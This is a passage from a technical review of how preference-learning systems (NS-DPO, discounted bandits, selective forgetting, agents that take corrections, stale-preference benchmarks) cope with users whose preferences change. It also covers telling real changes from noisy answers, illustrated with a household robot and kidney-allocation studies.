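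The simulation used the gradual quarter-circle path, with 20 comparisons at each of 100 steps. NS-DPO kept its accuracy on new pairs above 80% for any γ from 0.5 to 0.97, and behaved increasingly like DPO above 0.97. The theorem's formula would give a γ of about 0.94 here, which is within that range. A windowed version of DPO eventually did as well as NS-DPO with a window of 33 steps, exactly the length of the stable period after the drift. Larger windows did worse because they included older, conflicting answers, and a 10-step window made training slow.

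The experiments that matter most for sudden changes used a language model, Llama-2-7B, and 10,000 pairs of responses scattered at random over 100 time steps. Two automatic reward models supplied the labels, PairRM before the change point and ArmoRM from then on. The change came at step 51, 66 or 81, and the share of pairs on which the two labellers disagreed ranged from 50% to 100%. The test asked whether the tuned model's implied rewards agreed with ArmoRM on 500 further pairs. NS-DPO used γ = 0.95 throughout, which shifts the balance between old and new labels considerably:

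| Change at step | New labels, share by number | New labels, share by weight |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

Standard DPO learned the preferences reflected in most of the data. When the change came late and most labels flipped, it learned the old labeller's preferences, and NS-DPO outperformed it by as much as 20 percentage points. When about 70% of labels or fewer flipped, the two methods performed about equally well on this dataset. That threshold is high, since a person who changes their mind about how cautious a chatbot should be would probably reverse far fewer than 70% of their judgements.

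In a second dataset, the labels switched from a helpfulness score to a safety score. NS-DPO was ahead even with 70% of labels flipped, and its lead was larger when the change was more recent. On a third dataset, where preferences drifted gradually, putting the date of each comparison in the prompt without discounting made no meaningful difference.

NS-DPO also matched DPO when preferences didn't change. Son and colleagues conclude that using it will not hurt when nobody knows whether they have shifted. I put less weight on this than Son and colleagues do.

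With 100 comparisons per step, discounting at γ = 0.95 still leaves an effective sample of about 3,850. Marta's robot gets only one answer per step, so the same discount would leave it an effective sample of 39.

Other features of the experiments make them easier than real use. No person changed their mind in any of them, because reward models supplied the labels or, in the third dataset, survey results from different countries did. In the second dataset the discount factor came from the known change point t_c, through the formula

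$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{\ln 100}{100 - t_c}.$$

This choice guarantees that an answer from just before the change has less than 1% of the weight of the newest one, which comes close to specifying which answers to discard. The first dataset is better evidence because γ stayed at 0.95 wherever the change occurred. Llama-2-7B is also old and small by current standards, though the argument about weights doesn't depend on model size.

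### Discounting a robot's questions

*Time-Varying Preference Bandits for Robot Behavior Personalization* (2024) applies the same idea to comparisons of robot trajectories, under the name discounted preference bandits. After each batch of answers, the robot refits its reward weights by maximising a discounted likelihood. It then looks for pairs with a large estimated difference in reward, adding a bonus for pairs it is unsure about. Because the bonus also uses discounted data, uncertainty rises again in directions the robot hasn't asked about lately.

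The regret bound is of order C√(dT), where C is the number of change points, d the number of features and T the number of rounds. Unlike the bound for NS-DPO, it depends on the number of changes. The discount factor, 1 − 1/√(dT), can be set without knowing that number in advance. The average regret per round goes to zero as long as C grows more slowly than √T.

The bound is of little use for short interactions. Its proof assumes the worst possible loss in every round of a block that follows each change. With four features and 300 rounds, the prescribed discount factor is about 0.971 and the block is about 123 rounds long, so two changes would cover about 246 of the 300 rounds.

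In a simulated driving task with four features, the simulated person's weights jumped a distance of 1.27 at round 100 and 1.78 at round 200. Discounted preference bandits recovered after both jumps, while the comparison methods, which came from work on fixed preferences, adapted poorly. In a different task where the preference stayed fixed, the new method learned about as fast as the best of the others. The paper attributes the faster adaptation to discounting, but the method also chooses questions differently, and the reported comparisons don't separate the two effects.

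Two small studies tested discounting with human participants. In the first, nine men watched a robot arm move an object past a laptop, and halfway through the experimenters put a wine glass nearby. Participants rated the final behaviour as closer to what they wanted when the robot used discounting than when it used the strongest comparison method (p < 0.05). In the second, ten people repeatedly judged a simulated ball-tossing task, and the experimenters hoped their preferences would shift as they got used to the robot. Discounting again performed better (p < 0.001).

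These are among the few results in which the changing answers came from people, but they are an easy test. The arm study had only eight rounds of questions, so few outdated answers could accumulate, and even a pooled learner could have outweighed them fairly soon. The robot also had no feature for the wine glass, so, as with the hot stove, the context may have changed rather than what people valued.

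### Forgetting only what has changed

Discounting reduces the weight of every answer at the same rate, so after Marta's reversal on speed it would also discard most of her still valid answers about noise. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) proposes forgetting selectively. Its system chooses among responses from several language models and receives the user's rating of the one it picks. It keeps a matrix recording how much evidence it has in each direction of its feature space. When its prediction error exceeds the user's recent average, it adds uncertainty back along the features of the response it misjudged, in proportion to the squared error, and leaves the other directions unchanged.

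The test of selective forgetting used ratings that 1,500 people gave to responses from 21 language models, and simulated a change in preferences by inverting all the ratings of some users. With half the users' ratings inverted, selective forgetting reached an average reward of 0.641 on a scale from 0 to 1. A learner that updated online but never explored reached 0.601, the best sliding window 0.560, and random choice 0.542. With three quarters of the users' ratings inverted, a model that stopped learning before the change scored 0.480, worse than random choice. When no ratings were inverted, selective forgetting reduced the average reward only slightly, from 0.684 to 0.681.

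The comparison is weaker evidence against discounting than it looks. An inversion reverses everything a user likes, whereas the method is motivated by partial changes. The discounted baseline applied its discount to the evidence matrix. With a factor of 0.999 it did as well as the version without selective forgetting, but with 0.99 it did about 6 points worse than the full method. All the online learners fitted their reward models to at most the 2,000 most recent ratings, which is already a sliding window. The experiment therefore mainly tests how a system should forget its confidence, and is weaker evidence about how it should weight old comparisons. The feedback after deployment also consisted of ratings, which carry more information than a choice between two options.

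A more drastic option is to fine-tune the old reward model on new answers alone. *FLoRA* (2025) tested this with 200 synthetic comparisons from a simulated person who wanted a robot to close a drawer from the right-hand side. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reward model gave high scores only to a narrow region of the robot's possible states and actions. A policy trained on it learned to avoid the left side of the drawer but performed much worse on the overall task, because 200 comparisons were far too few to re-teach what closing a drawer involves.

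Systems that store preferences as explicit statements, like the drink-fetching assistant of Liang and colleagues, can avoid averaging because one clear correction can outweigh any number of old choices. This works for a favourite drink, but it is harder to see how it would work for a preference that nobody can put into words, which is where comparisons are most useful.

*PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) learns how much weight a shopper gives to different aspects of a product from feedback on review summaries. Each update multiplies the weights, so a weight that reached zero could never recover, and the method therefore keeps every weight above a small minimum. When a simulated shopper's interest moved from one aspect to another over a short period, the learned weights followed with a lag. The learning rate shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of interactions, so the same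 shift would take longer to register after a longer history, which is a mild form of the pooling problem.

### From a corrected reward to corrected behaviour

Even after the reward model has adjusted to the new preferences, the system's behaviour doesn't change until the policy adjusts too. In the robot experiments above, there is almost no delay, because the robot scores candidate trajectories and picks the best. A trained policy has to learn the new behaviour, and how long that takes depends on the algorithm.

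Experiments that combine comparisons of trajectories, a trained policy and a reversal halfway through training are hard to find. The simulated driver experiment had reversals but no trained policy. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark that trains policies from simulated teachers' comparisons, found that existing methods often did poorly when teachers gave wrong labels. Those teachers made occasional mistakes rather than changing their preferences, so the result is only indirect evidence about reversals. For a learner that pools old and new answers, outdated answers are also wrong labels, and they are probably more harmful than random mistakes because they all point the same way.

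Steinparz, Schmied and colleagues (2022) provide the nearest evidence in *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent collected coloured items in a simulated world, earning +1 for green and −1 for red, and the rewards swapped at regular intervals. The agent received the true reward at every step, so any delay in adapting came from the policy alone. They compared PPO, an algorithm that learns from fresh experience, with DQN, which stores past experience in a *replay buffer* and keeps learning from it. PPO adapted, but less well to abrupt swaps than to gradual ones. It struggled most with abrupt swaps every 100,000 steps, which suggests that recovery took up a good part of each interval. DQN did not recover in any condition.

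DQN had trouble partly because its buffer still held rewards from before the swap, and partly because it had nearly stopped exploring by then. It did recover from abrupt swaps a million steps apart when it had a smaller buffer and a fresh round of exploration after each swap, but this required knowing when the swaps would happen.

A system with a learned reward model has an advantage here because it can recompute old rewards. Several methods for learning from trajectory comparisons rescore the whole buffer every time the reward model changes. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested the effect of rescoring in a simulated walking task and found that performance suffered when a batch of stored experience kept its initial reward labels of zero. Rescoring removes the outdated rewards from the buffer, but the policy still has to learn from the new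 ones.

Zhang (2025), in *ARF-RLHF*, found a similar effect with language. The system estimates satisfaction from the user's next message instead of asking for comparisons, and an adaptive scorer learns from those estimates. Zhang simulated shifts by feeding in a different kind of data every 500 steps and making the feedback on earlier kinds negative. When the system rescored stored examples, the scores for two reversed kinds correctly fell, by 9.4% and 0.5%. Without rescoring, they rose by 7.8% and 3.7%. The rescoring rule blends the new score with the old one and, surprisingly, gives the old one more weight the more the two disagree, so it adjusts scores least where the preference has changed most.

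When the same system's scorer was trained only on fresh data, it reached 60.6% accuracy on the newest task, but its accuracy on a broad test of satisfaction fell from 73.8% to 59.3%. Replaying old data half the time gave 56.4% on the newest task and 70.9% on the broad test. Zhang's experiments used language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and included no human evaluation, and the scorer that supplied the satisfaction estimates was right only 70 to 76% of the time.

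For chatbots there is a further source of lag, which more training does not remove. The penalty in RLHF holds the new policy close to a reference model, and *Controllable AI* (2026) points out that such an anchor limits how far a policy can drift but does nothing to repair a stale reward. If the reference model itself learned from outdated answers, the anchor also holds back the correction. Suppose it gives long replies nine times as often as short ones, and the user now prefers short replies by a reward gap of 2.2. By the formula for the best penalised policy, the odds of a long reply become

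$$9 \times e^{-2.2/\tau}.$$

At τ = 1 this is about 1, so a fully trained policy with a perfectly corrected reward model still gives long replies half the time. At τ = 0.1, the value in the NS-DPO experiments, long replies almost disappear. A weaker penalty lets the policy follow the new preference but also exposes it to errors in the reward model. Those errors are likely to be largest just after a change, when few new answers have come in.

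## When a learner chooses questions from outdated beliefs

Discounting can correct an outdated estimate only if new answers arrive. The calculations so far have assumed that Marta's robot asks about the two routes every day, whatever its current estimate. A robot that uses active querying asks the questions it expects to learn most from. After 200 consistent answers, it expects to learn almost nothing by asking about the routes again, so it asks about something else and doesn't find out that Marta has reversed her preference.

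Suppose the robot keeps a separate estimate for each pair of options and picks the question with the most expected information, which is how much the answer should reduce the robot's uncertainty. After 180 taps for the fast route and 20 for the careful one, another question about the routes should yield about 0.0036 bits. A question about a new pair, such as two ways of stacking plates, should yield 0.28 bits, nearly 80 times as much. Expected information depends almost entirely on how often the robot has asked the question, so the robot won't return to the routes until it has about 200 answers on every other pair. With ten other pairs and one question a day, that takes more than five years.

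*Uncertainty sampling*, a simpler rule, can be even worse. It picks the pair whose predicted outcome is closest to 50-50. If Marta doesn't care which of two tablecloths the robot lays, that prediction stays near 50% no matter how often she answers, and the robot could keep asking about tablecloths indefinitely.

Researchers who work on data streams know this problem well. *Active learning with drifting streaming data* explains that the usual rules for choosing which cases to ask about concentrate on uncertain ones near the decision boundary, where a model's prediction flips, and may miss changes further away. The survey *Active learning for data streams* (2023) points out that if the right answers change but the inputs look the same, nobody can detect the change without collecting answers. This is the situation for Marta's robot, because the clips of the two routes look the same to it as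 they did before her grandson moved in.

The problem is less severe when one set of weights covers many pairs. Suppose the robot estimates that Marta's weights on speed and quietness are both 1. If one trip is faster by 1 and the other quieter by 1, the robot predicts an even split, so it is likely to ask about them. If her weight on speed then flips to −1, she picks the faster trip only 12% of the time. Repeated lopsided answers where the robot predicted an even split make it revise its weights, although at first the answers don't show whether she likes speed less or quietness more. A change stays completely hidden only if it affects none of the questions the robot still asks.

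### Active querying against random questions

In simulations for *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) found that how much this matters in practice depends on the size of the change and the number of features. They studied moral choices, such as which of two patients should get a kidney. They cite a study by Boestler and colleagues in which people made 60 such choices a day for ten days, and many weighted the patients' features quite differently from one day to another.

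The simulated people in the experiment had one weight per feature and always chose the option with the higher reward. Each answered up to 50 comparisons and changed preferences once, after 10, 20 or 30 of them. Some narrowed their attention to the feature that had mattered most to them, and others to one picked at random. A third group went from using one feature to using all of them, and a fourth replaced all their weights with new random ones.

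Keswani and colleagues compared three ways of choosing questions. The first picked pairs at random. The second, a form of uncertainty sampling, picked the pair closest to the model's current decision boundary from 1,000 candidates. The third, a Bayesian method, picked the candidate with the most expected information. All three then fitted the same kind of linear model to every answer so far. The score was the share of 1,000 new pairs on which the model predicted the person's current choice, averaged over 50 simulated people.

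Both active methods beat random questions before the change. With 5 features, the Bayesian method also recovered well afterwards. When people narrowed to their most important feature after 10 comparisons, it overtook random questions within another 10 on average, or within 20 when people replaced all their weights. The boundary method took longer. With 10 features and the same narrowing after 20 or 30 comparisons, neither active method beat random questions for the rest of the run, and they sometimes did worse. Recovery was poorest when people replaced all their weights.

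Milder changes caused much less trouble. When people narrowed their attention to their four most important features, or widened it from four features to all of them, both active methods recovered and stayed ahead. The Bayesian method also kept its lead when the weights were stable and only the answers were noisy, but it lost most of that lead when people's weights varied at random from question to question.

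All three learners pooled old and new answers, which held them all back. After a change at comparison 30, even the last model in the run was trained on more outdated answers than current ones. The differences between the learners must come from the questions they asked. An active learner may ask poor questions after the change because it aims them at the old preference. It may also need more evidence to overturn the old preference, because its good early questions taught it that preference more firmly. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

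Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring the earliest answers or weighting answers by age, so that recent ones determine the next question. They didn't test either approach, and they note that most such fixes require some advance knowledge of how the person's preferences will change. They also expect active querying to recover eventually, after more than 50 comparisons, but recovery that late is of little use when active querying is usually chosen because people won't answer many questions.

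### Correction after acting

An agent can also learn from how the user reacts to what it does. Liang and colleagues use this in a method called Personalized Agents from Human Feedback (PAHF). The agent keeps written notes on each user's preferences. Before acting, it looks up the relevant notes and asks a question if the request is still ambiguous. If the agent makes a mistake, the user corrects it, and a language model updates the notes. A correction is more trouble for the user than a question, because the agent has already done something wrong, such as bringing the wrong drink. But a correction can fix outdated notes even when the agent was confident and saw no need to ask.

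Their first result is that an agent that never learns from corrections can make a number of mistakes proportional to the number of rounds, T. In the proof, a user wants tea until some round and coffee from then on, with the switch equally likely to fall on any of the T rounds. The requests and the scene look the same throughout, and the agent asks no questions because it sees no ambiguity. It therefore gets no information about when the switch happens, so its choices can't depend on the timing.

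At round t, tea is wrong if the switch has already come, which has probability t/T. Coffee is wrong if the switch is still to come, which has probability (T − t)/T. The agent can't do better than the smaller of the two, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{mistakes}] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min(t,\,T-t) \;\approx\; \frac{T}{4}.$$

For 100 rounds that is 25 mistakes, which the agent could achieve only by switching blindly from tea to coffee halfway through. An agent that always serves tea makes about 50 mistakes on average.

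With corrections, the user responds to the first wrong cup after a switch by saying what they want now, and the agent updates its notes. It then makes no more mistakes of this kind until the next switch, so if preferences switch K times, it makes at most K such mistakes.

Questions beforehand deal with requests that are ambiguous from the start. If each question has m possible answers and every answer divides the probability of a wrong action by at least m, then k questions reduce it to at most m⁻ᵏ. With γ for the share of ambiguous rounds, an agent that uses both kinds of feedback makes an expected number of mistakes of order

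$$K + \gamma\, T\, m^{-k}.$$

If 100 of 1,000 rounds are ambiguous, asking one three-way question each time leaves up to 33 mistakes on those 100 rounds, while asking three leaves fewer than 4. The experiments allowed only one question per task.

The lower bound doesn't rule out scheduled check-ins, because agents in this setup may ask questions only on ambiguous rounds, and the proof assumes there are none. Suppose an agent could instead ask "Is it still tea?" on every hundredth round out of 10,000. With one switch, it would ask 100 questions and make at most 99 mistakes, while the agent in the proof makes at least 2,500 on average. In general, if there are T rounds, checking in every √T rounds limits both the number of questions and the mistakes per switch to about √T. This is worse than one mistake per switch, but much better than a number that grows in proportion to T.

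The lower bound also depends on the agent ignoring the possibility that preferences change. The paper calls a round ambiguous if the agent's best guess, given what it knows, has at least some fixed chance of being wrong. Halfway through the proof's example, an agent that knew a switch could come at any time would see an even chance that the user had already moved on to coffee. The round would then count as ambiguous, and the agent could ask. The bound probably applies to many current agents, but it isn't a limit on what questions can achieve.

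The guarantee for corrections depends on the corrections being accurate and complete. The agent has to learn enough from one correction to get every unambiguous request right until the next switch. If someone's tastes in drinks, snacks and storage all change at once, the agent may need a separate correction for each. If the user corrects only one mistake in five, the agent makes about five mistakes per switch.

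Mistaken corrections do more damage. If 1% of 10,000 rounds include a mistaken correction, the agent overwrites a correct note about 100 times, and each time it makes at least one mistake before the user puts it right. The number of mistakes then grows in proportion to time again. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no explicit way of handling mistaken feedback.

Even an accurate remark can be hard to interpret. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which learns from the follow-up messages people send to a chatbot, assumes only that these messages improve the next response on average. The model may misinterpret the feedback, and a follow-up may continue the task instead of correcting the answer. Someone who writes "now make it shorter" might dislike long replies or just need a summary as the next step.

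### The agents' results before and after a change

Liang and colleagues tested these ideas in four phases. Agents first learned users' preferences from feedback, then took a test without feedback. The users' preferences then changed, and the agents repeated the original training scenarios with different right answers and took a second test without feedback.

The agent faced two kinds of task. In the embodied tasks, it chose actions for a household or office robot, such as fetching a drink or putting something away, for 40 simulated users. To simulate a change in preferences, the researchers inverted the reasoning behind them. For example, a user called Alex had wanted herbal tea when drowsy, reasoning that rest cures fatigue, but after the change wanted an energy drink. In the shopping tasks, the agent picked one of three products for 20 simulated users, or none if every product had an unacceptable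 feature. For these tasks, the researchers simulated the change by reshuffling which features each user liked. They used language models to play the users and a fixed rule to judge the purchases.

| Success rate in tests | Embodied, before change | Embodied, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions beforehand only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
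| Corrections afterwards only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the embodied tasks, the agent that could ask questions only before acting ended up doing worse than one with no memory. It had written confident notes during the first phase, so it saw nothing ambiguous in the later requests and rarely asked, even though it was systematically wrong. In one example, a user called Avery had switched from herbal tea to coffee. The agent looked up its old note and fetched herbal tea without asking.

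The agent without memory improved from 32.3% to 44.8%, although it had no way to adapt, so the second test must have been easier for it. The designers had deliberately given the original users unconventional preferences, and inverting an odd preference often produces a normal one that a language model can guess, such as wanting an energy drink when drowsy. This makes the fall from 54.1% to 35.7% look worse, because the agent with outdated notes would have done better by ignoring them and guessing.

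In shopping, the agents that received corrections improved more than the agent that only asked beforehand. That agent still rose from 34.4% to 56.0%, which seems to contradict the theory, but its shortfall against the agent with both kinds of feedback grew from about 7 points to 14. In the embodied tasks, the shortfall grew from 16 points to 33. The shopping results were plausibly better because the agent knew much less about these users to begin with. Each product had several features, and a missing note about any of them could still lead the agent to ask a question and learn some of the new preferences.

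Replacing GPT-4o with the stronger GPT-4.1 as the agent in the embodied tasks didn't fix the problem. After preferences changed, the version that could ask questions beforehand and receive corrections afterward scored 78.8%, while the version that could only ask beforehand scored 35.1%. GPT-4.1 learned more from corrections than GPT-4o but still didn't ask when its notes were out of date.

The simulated users made adaptation easier by saying clearly that their preferences had changed. Avery, for example, told the agent that coffee had replaced herbal tea. Real users might make their own coffee without telling the agent that their preference had changed.

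### Changes that users don't announce

Several benchmarks from 2026 test whether language models keep using outdated stored preferences. Stronger models seem to avoid this when the user states the change. In *When Context Changes* (2026), a user switches from visual learning to reading, and a later message mentions the visual preference again but says it is no longer current. Moving such a reminder closer to the final question raised a small Qwen model's rate of outdated answers from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o gave no outdated answers in either case.

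Models do much worse when they have to infer a change from something else the user said. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 such scenarios for *STALE* with the help of language models and had experts check them. In one, a user who cycles to work every day mentions months later that they have broken a leg. The best model tested answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. Models often accepted requests that assumed the old situation still held, such as one for a maintenance plan for the bike the user supposedly still rode daily. However, a broken leg changes the user's circumstances and may not change how much they like cycling.

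*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) addresses changed preferences more directly. It contains six months of generated conversation for each of 360 simulated users. A user might become a chief executive and stop wanting Socratic discussion, but mention only the new job. A model then had to pick the best of five replies, one of which suited the old preference. The most accurate of 25 models was right 52.8% of the time.

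When models were wrong, they picked the outdated reply 29.2% of the time on average, compared with 25% if their errors had been evenly spread. They were also 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. Both effects appeared in all 25 models but were small. Outdated beliefs explain only part of the low scores. The questions were also deliberately hard, because Li and colleagues kept only those that five models had got wrong without seeing the history.

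The benchmark's most useful result for choosing questions comes from a smaller test of 200 items. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, were given only the relevant conversations and scored 27% and 58%. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 percentage points. An assistant could get that sentence by asking the user, but the benchmark didn't let models ask questions, so it didn't test whether they would ask at the right time.

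How an assistant stores preferences also affects whether it detects a need to ask. In a case study of one simulated user, *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) compared an assistant that kept an edited summary with one that retrieved individual records. The summary crossed out spicy food and pork when the user stopped liking them. The assistant with the summary earned 0.18 more reward over the user's 20 tasks, mostly because the other failed to retrieve preferences that were in its records.

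### Checking beliefs that seem settled

The simplest way to look for changes in settled preferences is to ask some questions at random. *Confidence Decision Trees via Online and Active Learning for Streaming (BIG) Data* (2016) describes a scheme that chooses some questions by uncertainty and others at random. It looks for changes only in the answers to the random questions, because active querying alters the mix of questions. If Marta's robot moves from easy questions about routes to hard ones about tablecloths, it will predict her answers less well even though her preferences haven't changed.

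Random questions can take a long time to reach the right topic. If the robot makes one random check a week across eleven pairs, the routes come up about once in eleven weeks. *Clustering Based Active Learning for Evolving Data Streams*, by Ienco, Bifet and colleagues, describes a way to spread questions more evenly. The learner sorts incoming cases into groups and asks about the most uncertain representative case in each group in turn. One of the paper's motivating examples is a news reader whose interests change, but its tests used data on subjects such as electricity prices and forest cover. The method outperformed existing strategies in those tests. But when there are fewer questions than groups, it covers only the groups with the most mixed predictions, so it could still miss an outdated belief that the learner holds with confidence.

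A household robot should probably focus on checking the beliefs it acts on most often. The robot carries dishes every day, so an outdated belief about the routes causes Marta far more trouble than one about tablecloths.

Discounting can also produce check-ins without a separate schedule. As the robot's evidence about the routes loses weight, the robot becomes less certain about them, so with active querying it asks about them again. This works only if the rule for choosing questions uses the discounted evidence, as it did in the discounted preference bandits.

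How often to check depends on the cost of interrupting someone. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, give a simple condition for a single decision. Let κ be the cost of a question, measured as a fraction of the cost of a mistake, and ε the probability that the answer is wrong. Asking is worthwhile if

$$\kappa + \varepsilon < \text{the probability of error without asking}.$$

If asking a question is a tenth as bad as making a mistake and 5% of answers are wrong, the robot should ask once its own chance of error exceeds 15%. A robot that is certain of Marta's preference and assumes it never changes will never reach that threshold. If it assumes a 1% chance each day that she has reversed her preference, it reaches the threshold after 17 days without new information. It should ask somewhat sooner, since the answer will also help on later days.

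The system that Hossain and colleagues built considers asking a question when it reads something that might affect a stored preference, rather than on a schedule. It asks if it is too unsure what to do with the new information. In tests on simulated users, it asked in 7.8% of interactions, and removing the questions lowered the share of genuine changes it followed by 3.6 percentage points. The researchers also replayed conversations from 40 real people, but stored annotations supplied the answers without error, so the replay couldn't show how often people would answer carelessly or get annoyed.

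Life events are a better cue than the calendar. Li and colleagues also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks. Participants named a new experience they were planning and rated six preferences it might affect, once beforehand and again two weeks later. Of 470 events that took place or were under way, 17.5% came with two to five of the six preferences shifting by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of those shifts may be rating noise, and participants had picked preferences they thought might change. Still, 17.5% is far above the 1% assumed for an ordinary day. A robot that learns there is a new baby in the home should ask about the routes that evening, even if it is sure of the answer.

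## Telling a changed preference from a noisy answer

Suppose the robot asks about the routes that evening and Marta taps the careful one. Before her grandson arrived, she tapped the fast route nine times in ten, so we should expect one careful tap in ten even if her preference hasn't changed. The robot can't tell from this tap alone whether it was a slip or the first sign of a new preference.

Still, a careful tap is nine times as likely if she has reversed as if she hasn't, so the robot should multiply its odds that she has reversed by nine, the *likelihood ratio*. On an ordinary day, with an assumed 1% chance of a reversal, the odds start at 1 to 99 and one careful tap moves them to 1 to 11, so a slip is still much more likely. A second careful tap in a row raises the probability of a reversal to 45%, and a third raises it to 88%. If the robot knows about the baby and starts from even odds,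 the first careful tap raises the probability to 90%.

### How many answers it takes

Multiplying ratios is the same as adding their logarithms. Each careful tap adds log 9, or about 2.20, to the evidence for a reversal, and each fast tap subtracts the same amount. If she really has reversed, nine taps in ten are careful, so the evidence grows by an average of 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = 1.76 per answer. This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the same quantity that RLHF uses to keep a new policy near its reference model. Here it measures how much one answer tells the learner, on average, when the new preference is the true one. With p for the old probability of a fast tap and q for the new one, it is

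$$D(q \,\|\, p) = q \log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

To favour a reversal by 1000 to 1, the evidence has to reach log 1000, or about 6.91. At 1.76 per answer, that takes about 4 answers. If the starting odds of a reversal are 1 to 99, a ratio of 1000 to 1 raises them to only about 10 to 1.

| Chance of a fast tap, before and after | Average evidence per answer | Answers needed for 1000 to 1 |
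|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 0.1 | 1.76 | 4 |
| 0.9 to 0.5 | 0.51 | 14 |
| 0.73 to 0.27 | 0.46 | 15 |
| 0.9 to 0.6 | 0.31 | 22 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.23 | 31 |
| 0.6 to 0.4 | 0.08 | 85 |

(The true averages are a little higher, 5 in the first row and 90 in the last, because the evidence moves in jumps and overshoots the target.)

If a robot asks one question a day, it can take twelve weeks to be sure that a mild preference has reversed. When the reward gap between two options is small, halving it roughly quadruples the number of answers needed to detect the change. But a mistake about a mild preference also matters less.

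These figures are optimistic because they assume that the robot is given both probabilities and that any change came before the first answer it counts. Detection algorithms have to work without that information.

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people almost never choose the worse option when the other is much better. With a reward gap of 5, they do so less than 1% of the time, so a single such answer favours a reversal of preference by e⁵, or about 148 to 1. But people also misread questions and tap the wrong clip, even when the question is easy. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a paper on robot learning, tests its method with two kinds of simulated teacher. One follows the Bradley-Terry model, and the other picks the worse option in a fixed 10% or 15% of answers, however easy the question. If 10% of answers are careless mistakes of this kind, no single answer can favour a reversal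 by more than 9 to 1. A learner that ignores careless mistakes will therefore take some of them for changed preferences, mostly on questions where its prediction was most confident.

The preference itself can be noisy too. In their simulations of active querying, Keswani and colleagues distinguish response noise, which is greatest when two options are nearly equal, from *preference noise*, where the person's weights are redrawn at random from the same distribution for each question. Such a person could firmly prefer speed on Monday and care on Tuesday without any lasting change. The robot couldn't tell this from Tuesday's answer alone, so it would have to see whether the new preference persisted.

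### Asking people the same question again

Measuring how much real answers vary requires asking the same people the same questions repeatedly. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) did this in the study of kidney choices mentioned earlier. The patients were fictional, described by features such as the years of life each would gain. The study repeated six of the 60 questions in every session, changing the order of the patients and features so that people would be less likely to recognise the questions.

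The analysis covered 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second. When nearly everyone agreed on the right patient, individuals gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the three controversial questions in the second study, they gave a different answer 12 to 14% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 never changed their answer to any of the six questions.

Few of these changes were misclicks. When the second study asked people to confirm each choice, they went back and altered it in fewer than 2% of trials. How close the two options were seems to matter more, because people were less consistent when their other answers implied that they gave the two patients similar priority. The Bradley-Terry model predicts this pattern for someone whose preferences are completely stable.

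Boerstler and colleagues also looked for changes in how people weighed the features. They fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often two models of the same person predicted the same choice. In the second study, the models agreed 79.6% of the time on average. Some disagreement is inevitable because each model was fitted to only sixty answers. To estimate how much, the researchers simulated a chooser who applied one fixed set of rules without error, and models of this chooser agreed 88.6% of the time. They interpreted the 9-point gap as evidence that people's decision-making changed between sessions. But models of someone with fixed preferences and ordinary response noise would also agree less than 88.6% of the time, so noise could explain some or even all of the gap.

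### A larger study of change and noise

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the experiment with more people. They analysed responses from 404 participants who completed at least three of five sessions, usually about two days apart. Each session had 60 comparisons, and the patients now had eight features. Six scenarios appeared twice in every session. In two of these, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. The other four were harder because an equal number of features favoured each patient.

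Their first measure, *response stability*, is the share of the time that person i gives their usual answer to a repeated scenario S:

$$\mathrm{RS}(S; i) = \frac{\text{times } i \text{ chose their more frequent answer to } S}{\text{times } i \text{ saw } S}.$$

It runs from 0.5 to 1. The second measure, *model stability*, compares models fitted to two different sessions. If the models agree on a share p_obs of random comparisons, and chance alone would produce agreement on a share p_exp, then

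$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{p_{\mathrm{obs}} - p_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1 - p_{\mathrm{exp}}},$$

averaged over samples of comparisons. Two models that agree 80% of the time, where chance would give 50%, score 0.6. Identical models score 1, and a complete reversal scores −1 if chance agreement is 50%.

On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the scenario. They did so more often on scenarios they found difficult, and participants who used more features were less stable. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is not just random noise. The link with difficulty only weakly supports this, because close calls produce noisier answers even when preferences are fixed. Model stability also fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation of −0.12), which is harder to explain by constant noise.

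The researchers then split participants at the median of each measure, adding up model stability over consecutive sessions.

| Responses | Models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | The same narrowing, from a more complex starting point |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They used many features throughout, with little change |
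| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They used the most features, and the weights kept shifting |

The last group looks most like people whose preferences are changing, but the evidence is ambiguous. The measure of shifting weights is a running total, so it can only go up, even if only the error in each session's fit is changing. These participants also answered faster than the 55 with unstable responses but stable models, and the paper suggests that they may have answered more randomly.

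People who were unstable on both measures were harder to predict than people who were stable on both. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group with a neural network trained on each person's own comparisons, and 5 points higher with a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on everyone's answers together. The higher error alone is weak evidence that their preferences changed, because even a perfect model of a noisy person would often mispredict their next answer.

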